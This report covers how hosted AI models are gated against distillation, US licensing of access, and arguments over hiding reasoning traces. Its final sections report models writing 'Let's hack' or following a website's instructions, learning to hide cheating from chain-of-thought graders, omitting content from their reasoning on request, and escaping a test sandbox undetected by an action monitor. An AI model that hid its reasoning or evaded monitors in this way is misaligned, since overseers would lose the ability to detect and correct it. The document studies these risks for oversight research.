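# Controlling access to hosted AI models and protecting their chains of thought

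## How hosted AI models are served and what their outputs can reveal

Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, run on servers owned by their developers or by cloud companies. Users send text to the model over the internet and get text back, but they never receive a copy of the model. This arrangement is called hosted access, and the service that runs the model and answers requests is called a serving platform. Controlling access to a hosted model means deciding who may have an account on the platform, what they may use the model for, how much they may use it, and how much of the model's work the replies contain.

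Policymakers came to this subject through hardware controls. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and therefore to compute, the chips and processor time used to train or run a model. Some people in AI policy argue that controls on chips and electricity leave a gap, because a company that cannot buy enough chips can still pay to use a finished American model and train its own model on the replies. Some opponents of that view want governments to pursue fraudulent accounts but leave the training itself lawful. Others want models and their outputs to be as open as possible. All these positions rely on claims about what a platform can observe and what a model's replies reveal, which depend on how the service works.

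### From weights to a reply

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. Given some text, the program uses the weights to calculate the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Training sets a model's weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model takes in enormous quantities of text, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict what comes next. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may give it high-quality solutions to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or set it hard problems and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Answering a customer's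 question afterwards uses the weights but does not change them.

A company can build an OpenAI model into its own software through an API, the interface through which the software sends requests to the hosted model and receives replies. The company opens an account and gets an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Its software then sends OpenAI's server the key, the name of the model, the prompt (the text of the question or instruction) and, optionally, a setting for how much effort the model should spend. The server checks the key and runs the model on the prompt. A reasoning model generates working before it writes the answer, and according to OpenAI's documentation this working can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The server returns the answer with a count of the tokens. OpenAI charges for both the working and the answer, although the customer sees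 only the answer. The model's weights never leave the server. OpenAI's ChatGPT works in much the same way, except that OpenAI's own software composes the request.

Each request also tells the provider something about the sender. CNAS sorts this information into four kinds of signal:

- the text of the prompts and of the model's outputs;
- identity, such as the API key, email address, credit card and billing address;
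- network origin, such as the internet address that the request came from;
- behaviour over time, such as the volume of requests or the same template turning up across many accounts.

A provider can add a know-your-customer check to verify a customer's identity, ownership and location before or during service. API gating is the wider practice of limiting who may use an API, for what purposes, how much, and what the replies contain. OpenAI combines the two when, according to its documentation, an organisation may have to verify itself before its software can receive summaries of the newest models' reasoning.

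### Four routes to a model, and who sees the request

On the developer's own API or app, the developer runs the model and has all four kinds of signal in one place.

Customers can also buy a developer's model through a cloud company, and who can see their prompts and replies then depends on who operates the servers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Anthropic delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, so Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the replies. Anthropic still requires that human reviewers be able to look at the traffic for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, those reviewers work for AWS, which keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and does not pass them on. For an older model, Claude Opus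 4.8, AWS keeps no prompts or replies by default.

The arrangement can differ between products from the same cloud company. AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and where both companies process the data. Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry, bills customers through Microsoft, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic runs the model, on its own machines or Microsoft's, and processes the prompts and replies. CNAS describes cloud companies in general as holding the signals while developers may see little or nothing. This is true of Bedrock but not of Claude on Foundry, so a rule that treated all cloud sales alike would sometimes make the company that sees less responsible for monitoring.

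An aggregator gives customers one API and one bill for many providers. The best known is OpenRouter, which Real Python's *OpenRouter* describes as routing requests to over 400 models from more than 70 providers, paid for from a prepaid balance. At least two companies handle each prompt, the aggregator and the provider that runs the model. OpenRouter stores metadata about every request, such as token count and latency, and samples a small number of prompts to categorise them. The providers apply their own data retention policies, but they may not know who the customer is. CNAS points out that an aggregator can present its own credentials and network address in place of the customer's, and can spread one customer's requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole pattern. An ordinary aggregator does this openly and for convenience, whereas a proxy reseller sells access to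 hosted models through accounts it controls and hides the real user.

The last route is to run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on one's own computers. The developer receives no requests, so it cannot close the user's account or shorten the model's replies. Many people lack the hardware for this and use open-weight models through a hosting service. The host then receives their requests and can close accounts or shorten replies, like any other serving platform.

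### Chains of thought, hidden and visible

A chain of thought is the working, mostly in ordinary text, that a reasoning model writes before its answer. A recorded copy is called a reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes Claude using its chain of thought to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail.

A provider can return the full chain of thought, a short reasoning summary in its place, or an encrypted block. The customer's software cannot read the encrypted block but can send it back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Providers combine these forms. At Anthropic, a different model from the one that did the reasoning writes the summary. On Anthropic's newer models, the default reply contains an encrypted block and an empty summary field. Customers can request the summary, but no setting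 returns the raw text. OpenAI's hosted models also provide encrypted blocks, and summaries on request, but not the raw text.

The practice of hiding reasoning goes back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74 per cent with a single attempt at each. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) printed several chains of thought in full but announced that users would get only a summary, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. That option depends on monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect what the model is doing and why from its chain of thought. OpenAI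 conceded that the decision had disadvantages. One of them immediately annoyed developers, who had to pay for tokens that nobody outside OpenAI could read. Willison described this as frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead showed users the reasoning steps in a preview of its reasoning model. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, which it said performed on a par with o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. Anyone could download the weights under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence. Customers of the hosted version could also read the chain of thought, according to the company's announcement, which Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* reproduces in English.

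For a while it was unclear whether showing or hiding a model's full reasoning would become the common practice. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. A company can also apply different policies to different models. OpenAI later published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, that exposes its raw chain of thought, but told developers in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models would not do the same for the time being.

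### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the term often used to mean training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, which carry more information than the single output the teacher produces. Outside users of a hosted model rarely have those probabilities. The term now also covers collecting prompts and replies as training data, collecting reasoning traces where they are available, and using a strong model to judge a weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning.

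Much distillation is routine. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run or fit on a phone. CNAS notes that the image-generation company Black Forest Labs did so with its premium model. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions. DeepSeek's licence allowed anyone to train on R1's outputs, and the company published six smaller models that it had distilled from R1. It rated the larger ones level with OpenAI's o1-mini.

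Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or gets round its access limits. Companies and officials call this "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack", but they do not all use the term for the same conduct. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, applies it to malicious actors in general, who often have covert access and break the developer's terms. CNAS reserves it for large-scale extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that trained on Claude's replies in breach of contract could meet the first definition but would not meet the second.

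### One problem as two training examples

An arithmetic problem from Anthropic's documentation shows what a student model gets from an answer compared with a reasoning trace. The task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both.

If the teacher returns only the answer, 21, the training example is the question followed by two digits. Fine-tuning on it adjusts the student's weights to make "21" a more probable continuation of that question. The example doesn't show how 21 was derived, and a student can fit it by memorising the pair. The memorised pair doesn't help if 1071 is changed to 1072, which makes the correct answer 2.

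Now suppose the teacher returns its working as well:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

This is Euclid's algorithm. Each line divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, and the next line does the same with the smaller number and that remainder. The method works because any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide the remainder, 147, so the smaller pair has the same common divisors as the original pair. When the remainder reaches zero, the last divisor, 21, is the answer. For a student in training, each line is a separate target that follows from the previous line by one easy division. With enough traces like this, the student has a procedure to imitate that also works for other numbers. Applied to 1072 and 462, it reaches 2 after five divisions.

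The answer alone is still useful for training. If a student model can already make a decent attempt at the problem, it can try many times, and the training program can reward the attempts that end in 21. A calculator could check this sum, but CNAS argues that only a highly capable model can judge whether an attempt at harder work, such as converting an entire codebase to another programming language, has succeeded. A strong model's verdict is then useful even without its reasoning.

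Summaries fall between the two. A summary that read "used Euclid's algorithm" would name the method but omit the divisions. On a problem this short, though, a summary may omit nothing important. The three lines above, for example, appear in Anthropic's documentation as *summarised* thinking. Answers can also contain reasoning, even when the provider withholds the trace. OpenAI taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from its hidden chain of thought in the answer, to make up for hiding it.

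### What can leak

A rival can obtain a hosted model's weights, answers and reasoning traces, but by different means. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model and can run it without the provider. Copying them takes a break-in or an insider, and American developers have spent heavily on security against both. A distiller needs neither, because it only sends prompts and collects the text that comes back. As Sokhansanj stresses, the model remains a black box to the distiller, which must still train its own model on that text.

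The dispute over serving platforms is about the model's chain of thought, which a provider can withhold while still selling answers. Customers pay for the answers, so the provider has to provide those and can limit access only by choosing whom to serve and how much.

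## The case for controlling serving platforms as well as chips and electricity

Providers of hosted models choose whom to serve, and some people in AI policy think that governments should have a say in that choice, as they already do in who may buy advanced chips. The argument has four premises:

1. Chips and electricity limit who can train frontier models and run them at scale.
2. A served model passes some of its capability to whoever can query it.
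3. Controls on chips and electricity therefore leave a route open to a company that cannot get enough of either.
4. The operator of a serving platform can narrow that route, because it can identify users, watch how they use the model, limit the replies and withdraw service.

Most writers who defend one of these premises do not argue for the whole chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defends the first. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, so governments can find the sites. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them. Computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate several steps in making the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can copy and share them easily. But the operator of a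 hosted model keeps the weights and can refuse customers, much as a chip seller can.

Anthropic holds the second and third premises. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that distillation lets a competitor gain capabilities far faster and more cheaply than by developing them itself, and that this undermines export controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is more cautious. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that API access "partially" circumvents the chip controls, and notes disagreement about how much a distiller gains. A teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned, and they do not always improve the student.

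Anthropic also accepts most of the fourth premise, since it describes its own tools for detecting distillers and checking accounts. It comes closest to accepting the whole argument, although it discusses chips but not electricity.

### Three levers compared

| Lever | What it can observe | When it acts | Who operates it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and shipments, but not what the buyer later does with the chips | Before a company trains or serves a model | Export authorities, through licences | Buyers divert chips, rent them remotely or learn to do more with fewer |
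| Electricity | Large sites, from their power use, but not the work they do | Before a site opens or expands | Governments that approve power plants | Developers spread the work over smaller sites |
| Serving platforms | Accounts, payments, prompts, replies and volume, though several companies may each hold a part | At sign-up and at every request | The developer or cloud company that runs the model, sometimes under government orders | Resellers and false identities hide the user, and the buyer keeps every reply already sent |

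Electricity plays a small part in the argument because power use reveals the least about any particular developer. Comparing chips with platforms is more useful. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a government cannot recall an exported chip, but a cloud company can cut off a customer who rents one at any time. A serving platform can cut off customers too, but a distiller that has already saved a million replies can still train on them after losing its account. Saved replies, like exported chips, cannot be recalled, so a platform has to catch a distiller early.

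Anthropic claims that chip controls and platform controls reinforce each other. It says that extracting capabilities on a large scale takes advanced chips, so restricting chips limits distillation as well as ordinary training. Restricting access to models, in turn, keeps foreign developers from making up for the chips they lack. Anthropic adds that people unaware of distillation mistake rapid Chinese progress for evidence that chip controls have failed.

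Anthropic does not explain what the chips are for, but a distiller does need some to train its student model. The claim that chip and platform controls reinforce each other holds only if distillation saves a large share of the compute used in ordinary training and still needs a lot. If distillation needed hardly any chips, chip controls could not restrain it, and if it needed nearly as many as ordinary training, chip controls would already restrain it and platform controls would add little. Anthropic does not estimate how much compute distillation saves. IAPS repeats the claim but relies on Anthropic for it, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

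### From structured access to cloud intermediaries

The idea of controlling a model by keeping it on a server predates the dispute over Chinese distillation. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that AI developers had focused too much on what information to publish. A model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool that a developer can let people use without giving them the file.

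Publishing only part of a model is a poor compromise. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the final piece of code needed to generate text. This stopped only the users who didn't find substitute code online, and the rest could use the model without restriction.

Structured access, as Shevlane defined it, needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. Both work better when the model stays in the cloud, as OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 did. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.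 Because the model ran on a server, OpenAI could watch for violations, block the users responsible and change the rules later.

Shevlane had already listed distillation as a threat, under the name "model stealing", and suggested limiting the number of queries as a defence. Shevlane's concern was that a copy would lack the original's safety restrictions. Anthropic shares this concern and also raises the one about export controls.

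One objection to structured access is that it gives developers a great deal of power, and they have a commercial interest in how they use it. Shevlane answered that governments could set rules for developers to enforce, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes one possible scheme, which restricts access more tightly for more capable models. Anyone could use deliberately limited educational models anonymously. Users of more capable research models would have to register and identify themselves, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. This would be a drastic change, since developers now sell frontier models to the general public.

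Egan and Heim based their proposal on American banking rules, which require banks to identify their customers and the people who own or control them, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. They wanted companies that rent out compute to do the same for very large customers. The checks would begin at roughly the amount of compute used to train a model such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so they could measure compute use without looking at a customer's data. Egan and Heim also expected evasion. An AI developer could divide a big project into smaller ones, just as some bank customers split large sums across days and accounts when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000.

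*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for compute providers as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify customers' identities and activities, and sometimes enforce rules by refusing service. Heim and colleagues compare this to the duties of airlines, which must check passengers' identities and turn some of them away. They think a provider can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much compute the work has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot verify what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

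Neither paper was about selling answers from a hosted model, so citing them in favour of controlling serving platforms extends their arguments to a different product. Egan and Heim left out the compute that developers use to run models. Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models, although they thought the same roles might help if governments wanted to regulate those services.

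### Capability gained after training

Egan and Heim's threshold relies on the assumption that training compute indicates what a model can do. Two later arguments cast doubt on this assumption, which strengthens the case for monitoring models in use.

The philosopher Toby Ord made the first of them in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Reasoning models such as o1 often do better when they spend more compute on the question in front of them. Running a trained model is called inference, and Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing inference compute with pre-training compute, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

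effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to measure compute), a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If the model then spends 10,000 times the usual compute on a question, the rule treats this as equivalent to 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, orders of magnitude more training compute. On that question, the model performs like one trained with almost 10²⁷ operations, well above the threshold. Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, but notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, a small reasoning model.

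Other controls also become somewhat less effective. Developers can spread inference over many sites more easily than training, so they depend less on a single data centre with its own large power supply. Securing weights also matters less, because a thief must still pay for the inference. More of the capability comes from the compute a serving platform uses on each request, which the operator can measure.

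Ord's figures also show why a serving platform could not simply adopt a threshold set for training compute. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord assumes about 10¹² parameters (the model's weights), 10¹³ training tokens and 10³ tokens per answer, and roughly estimates compute by multiplying parameters by tokens. This gives 10²⁵ for training. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would come to 1.6 × 10²², about a six-hundredth as much. Even if the replies were ten times longer, the total would be less than a sixtieth of the training compute, and the exchanges were spread over thousands of accounts. A platform that checked only customers who used as much compute as a training run would therefore miss all of these accounts.

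Ord also considers a future less favourable to platform controls, in which developers use the extra inference compute during training, letting a model reason at length and then training a successor on the results. The strongest models could then stay inside the company, where there would be no outside customers to check. Ord discusses developers doing this with their own models, but the procedure suggests why a rival might want the outputs of someone else's reasoning model, since it could train on them without paying for the computation that produced them.

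The second argument comes from Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Position*, they look at everything that can make a model more capable without improving the base model. This includes Ord's extra inference, access to restricted assets such as a government's classified data, and tools and software built around the model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

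A developer that tests a model before release cannot anticipate all of these additions. Goemans and colleagues therefore consider monitoring models in the cloud by checking customers, screening content automatically and looking for unusual compute use. They think these signals are most promising in combination. If a classifier flagged dangerous content just as a customer's compute use jumped, a provider might have grounds to inspect selected logs, unless the activity matched a verified customer's known work. But Goemans and colleagues see "major hurdles", including privacy law, contracts and cost, and they are unsure whether dangerous uses would stand out from ordinary heavy use.

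Goemans and colleagues base their argument on misuse rather than distillation. Some of their evidence counts against relying on platforms. They report that one inference technique brought Qwen3-4B level with OpenAI's o3-mini at its high-effort setting, and Qwen3-4B is an open-weight model small enough for people to run on their own computers.

### Voluntary gating by developers

Developers can control access without new laws. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It looks for patterns of distillation in its API traffic, and it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters used most often. It also shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, suggests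 that controls outside a model, such as those in an API gateway, may hold up better than controls that depend on the model itself.

Anthropic's report shows how badly access controls can fail when the operator does not know who its users are. Chinese developers bought access from proxy resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic eventually attributed the campaigns, in Moonshot's case by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It discovered MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, but that campaign alone accounted for over 13 million exchanges.

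Even good detection may not be enough without penalties. IAPS argues that the Chinese companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service and went ahead because the likely consequences were trivial. The resellers earn more by selling more access, and no single developer can shut down their market. Banking history supports IAPS's case for penalties. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators failed to enforce the reporting rules for more than a decade, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

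IAPS therefore wants the US government to consider adding the companies responsible to the Entity List, which restricts their access to sensitive American goods and technology. It also suggests considering sanctions under a 2022 law against trade secret theft, although it concedes that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a new interpretation. These measures would punish distillers and resellers but leave developers to run their own checks.

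### Legal duties on cloud companies

Governments could instead require cloud companies to check their customers. In 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI set out to make American compute providers identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Since then, Washington has concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that US export controls restrict chip sales but do not clearly cover compute rented through the cloud. The bill would give the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, clear authority over remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it was still moving through Congress when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026)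 appeared on 30 July. A milder bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

BIS has since issued its own rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement, in force since 19 November, for advanced computing equipment in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The rule applies to the equipment and what it is used for. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

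These measures support the first premise better than the second. They are aimed at companies that rent chips, perhaps to train their own models, whereas a distiller buys a model's replies. The monitoring that Heim and colleagues proposed would not help much either, because it distinguishes training from inference, and a distiller's requests to a serving platform are inference, like everyone else's.

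A law aimed at distillation would therefore have to cover model services as well as rented chips, and place the duty on whichever company runs the model, which is Amazon on Bedrock but Anthropic on Foundry. It would also raise privacy problems. Compute providers can count chip-hours without reading customers' data, but counting requests would not reliably distinguish a distiller from a busy software company. The operator would need to examine prompts or patterns across accounts, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that content monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable.

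### State licensing of access

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its hosted models Mythos and Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement, which lasted 18 days, covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day.

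The government was worried about cyberattacks, not distillation. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a serious weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

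The episode is still a good test of the fourth premise. Anthropic withdrew service within hours, which shows that an operator can cut off access quickly. But it could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so a restriction on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone, including Americans.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it might collect data on citizenship and nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) presumes it did so to comply with the order. A licensing system based on nationality would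 push other providers to collect the same information from ordinary users.

Export licensing can cover hosted models only if remote use legally counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. The House seems to have agreed, since it passed a bill to extend the bureau's authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal powers.

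Rozenshtein finds the government's position partly plausible. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a reply that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify, though help with a spreadsheet presumably would not. To block all foreign use of a model, the government would have to argue that the model's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous replies. This reasoning would be harder to apply to distillation, in which each reply may be innocuous and the value comes from having millions of them.

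Licensing could also drive away the customers it is meant to control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from the June order that the US government can withdraw a commercially hosted frontier model at any time and without notice. This gives foreign companies a reason to look for a model they can run themselves or a supplier outside American control. Egan and Heim had earlier warned that a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese customers through the cloud would cost American companies business while China built up its own capacity or went elsewhere. American platforms would then have fewer foreign users to observe.

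Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. In July 2026, two members of the House proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in response to a different problem, a cyber incident involving two of OpenAI's models. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, and would require the companies to build the technical means to do so. Anthropic could already shut down its models in June, but it had no reliable way to exclude foreign users while still serving Americans.

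## The case for hiding chains of thought, and the case for letting outsiders read them

A provider that cannot tell who its customers are can still hide the full chain of thought from all of them. Companies that do this have three reasons. A rival can improve its own model more by training on reasoning traces than on answers alone. The traces can also contain dangerous or private material that the answers leave out. Finally, developers do not need to train a chain of thought to look acceptable if users never see it, which helps keep it informative for safety monitoring. Critics object that hiding the chain of thought also shuts out paying customers and independent researchers, and that it serves the companies' commercial interests.

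### Copying, and material the answer leaves out

A trace gives a student model a procedure to imitate, as the Euclid's algorithm example showed. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on distillation calls chains of thought a "prime target" for distillers. In 2024, OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on reasoning work it had invested in.

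Hiding the trace protects only some of that work. A customer can also ask a model to criticise someone else's reasoning or explain how it graded an answer, and the reply will contain reasoning that the customer has paid to read. The Frontier Model Forum lists both requests as common ways to distil a model, but notes that people also make them for innocent purposes. It takes experiments to measure how much a trace adds to a rival's training. Providers have also sometimes failed to keep traces hidden.

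Dangerous material can appear in a trace because developers train answers and reasoning differently. They train answers to follow their content policies, but OpenAI deliberately did not train o1's chain of thought to follow them. A model might therefore work through part of a dangerous procedure before refusing, and if the trace is hidden, the user would see only the refusal. OpenAI said it did not want to show users "an unaligned chain of thought".

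A trace can also contain private information. Suppose a shop builds a customer-service assistant on a hosted model. With every request, the shop's software sends the model confidential instructions, such as the largest refund the assistant may offer. The model might repeat that figure in its trace but leave it out of its answer. If the shop displayed the trace, any shopper could read the figure.

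### Hiding reasoning so that monitors can use it

OpenAI also wanted to keep the option of monitoring the chain of thought, and this part of its case takes longer to explain.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct final answers. If the chain of thought isn't graded, training gives the model no reason to make it look good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that it may then contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. They cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor, usually another AI model, can flag such remarks, and the developer can block the action or have someone review it.

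Now suppose the developer also grades the chain of thought and penalises any mention of cheating. A model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. The grader sees only the text, so it rewards both equally. After enough of this training, the monitor may find nothing wrong even when the model cheats. OpenAI concluded that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought.

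Another argument for hiding chains of thought is that some users would publish the worst passages, and the company would face complaints and perhaps lawsuits. It would then be tempted to train the chain of thought to look safe, which would ruin it for monitoring. If users see only a summary, the company can clean up the summary and leave the original alone.

Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, agree that showing the reasoning to users "could backfire" in this way. But they also say users could spot problems and report them, and they decline to recommend either policy. Their paper gives good support for not training on the chain of thought, but weaker support for hiding it.

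Hiding chains of thought is easy to confuse with not training on them. A developer could publish every trace without training on any, or hide its traces and train on them without telling anyone. The decision not to train protects the monitor, and hiding the text only makes that decision easier to keep.

Hiding chains of thought also leaves other pressures on them in place. Korbak and colleagues explain that training the answers to please people can change the reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both. A length penalty might cause a model to skip steps that a monitor needs, and much more reinforcement learning might let the text drift away from readable English. If a developer shows traces to the people it pays to rate answers, they may favour answers with pleasant reasoning, and a reward system built on their ratings will pass on that preference even if the traces are not part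 of its input.

Some training on the chain of thought can make it easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicit training for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had already degraded. This training rewards text that helps a monitor predict the model's behaviour, whereas harmful training rewards text that looks acceptable. It is not yet clear how well the gains survive further training.

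Being able to read chains of thought is worth some trouble. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that in almost every setting it studied, monitoring chains of thought worked substantially better than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. In a separate brief on monitoring, the Frontier Model Forum treats chain-of-thought monitoring as one fragile layer of protection among several.

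### Models that need to write less down

A monitor can read only what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing down some reasoning from tasks where it only tends to do so.

The distinction comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues thought that many of the most severe risks, especially those involving planning, would require reasoning of this length. If so, monitoring would work best against those risks, provided people could understand the text.

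On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published evidence that this advantage is shrinking. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the main figures.

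AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems solved by any earlier model in the tests would take about six minutes. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test shows what they can do. AISI has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

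In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated actions.

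The sandbox result suggests that watching actions alone is becoming less reliable, in which case developers would need readable reasoning more, just as models are writing less of it. The result does not show how well a monitor would have done if it could read the reasoning.

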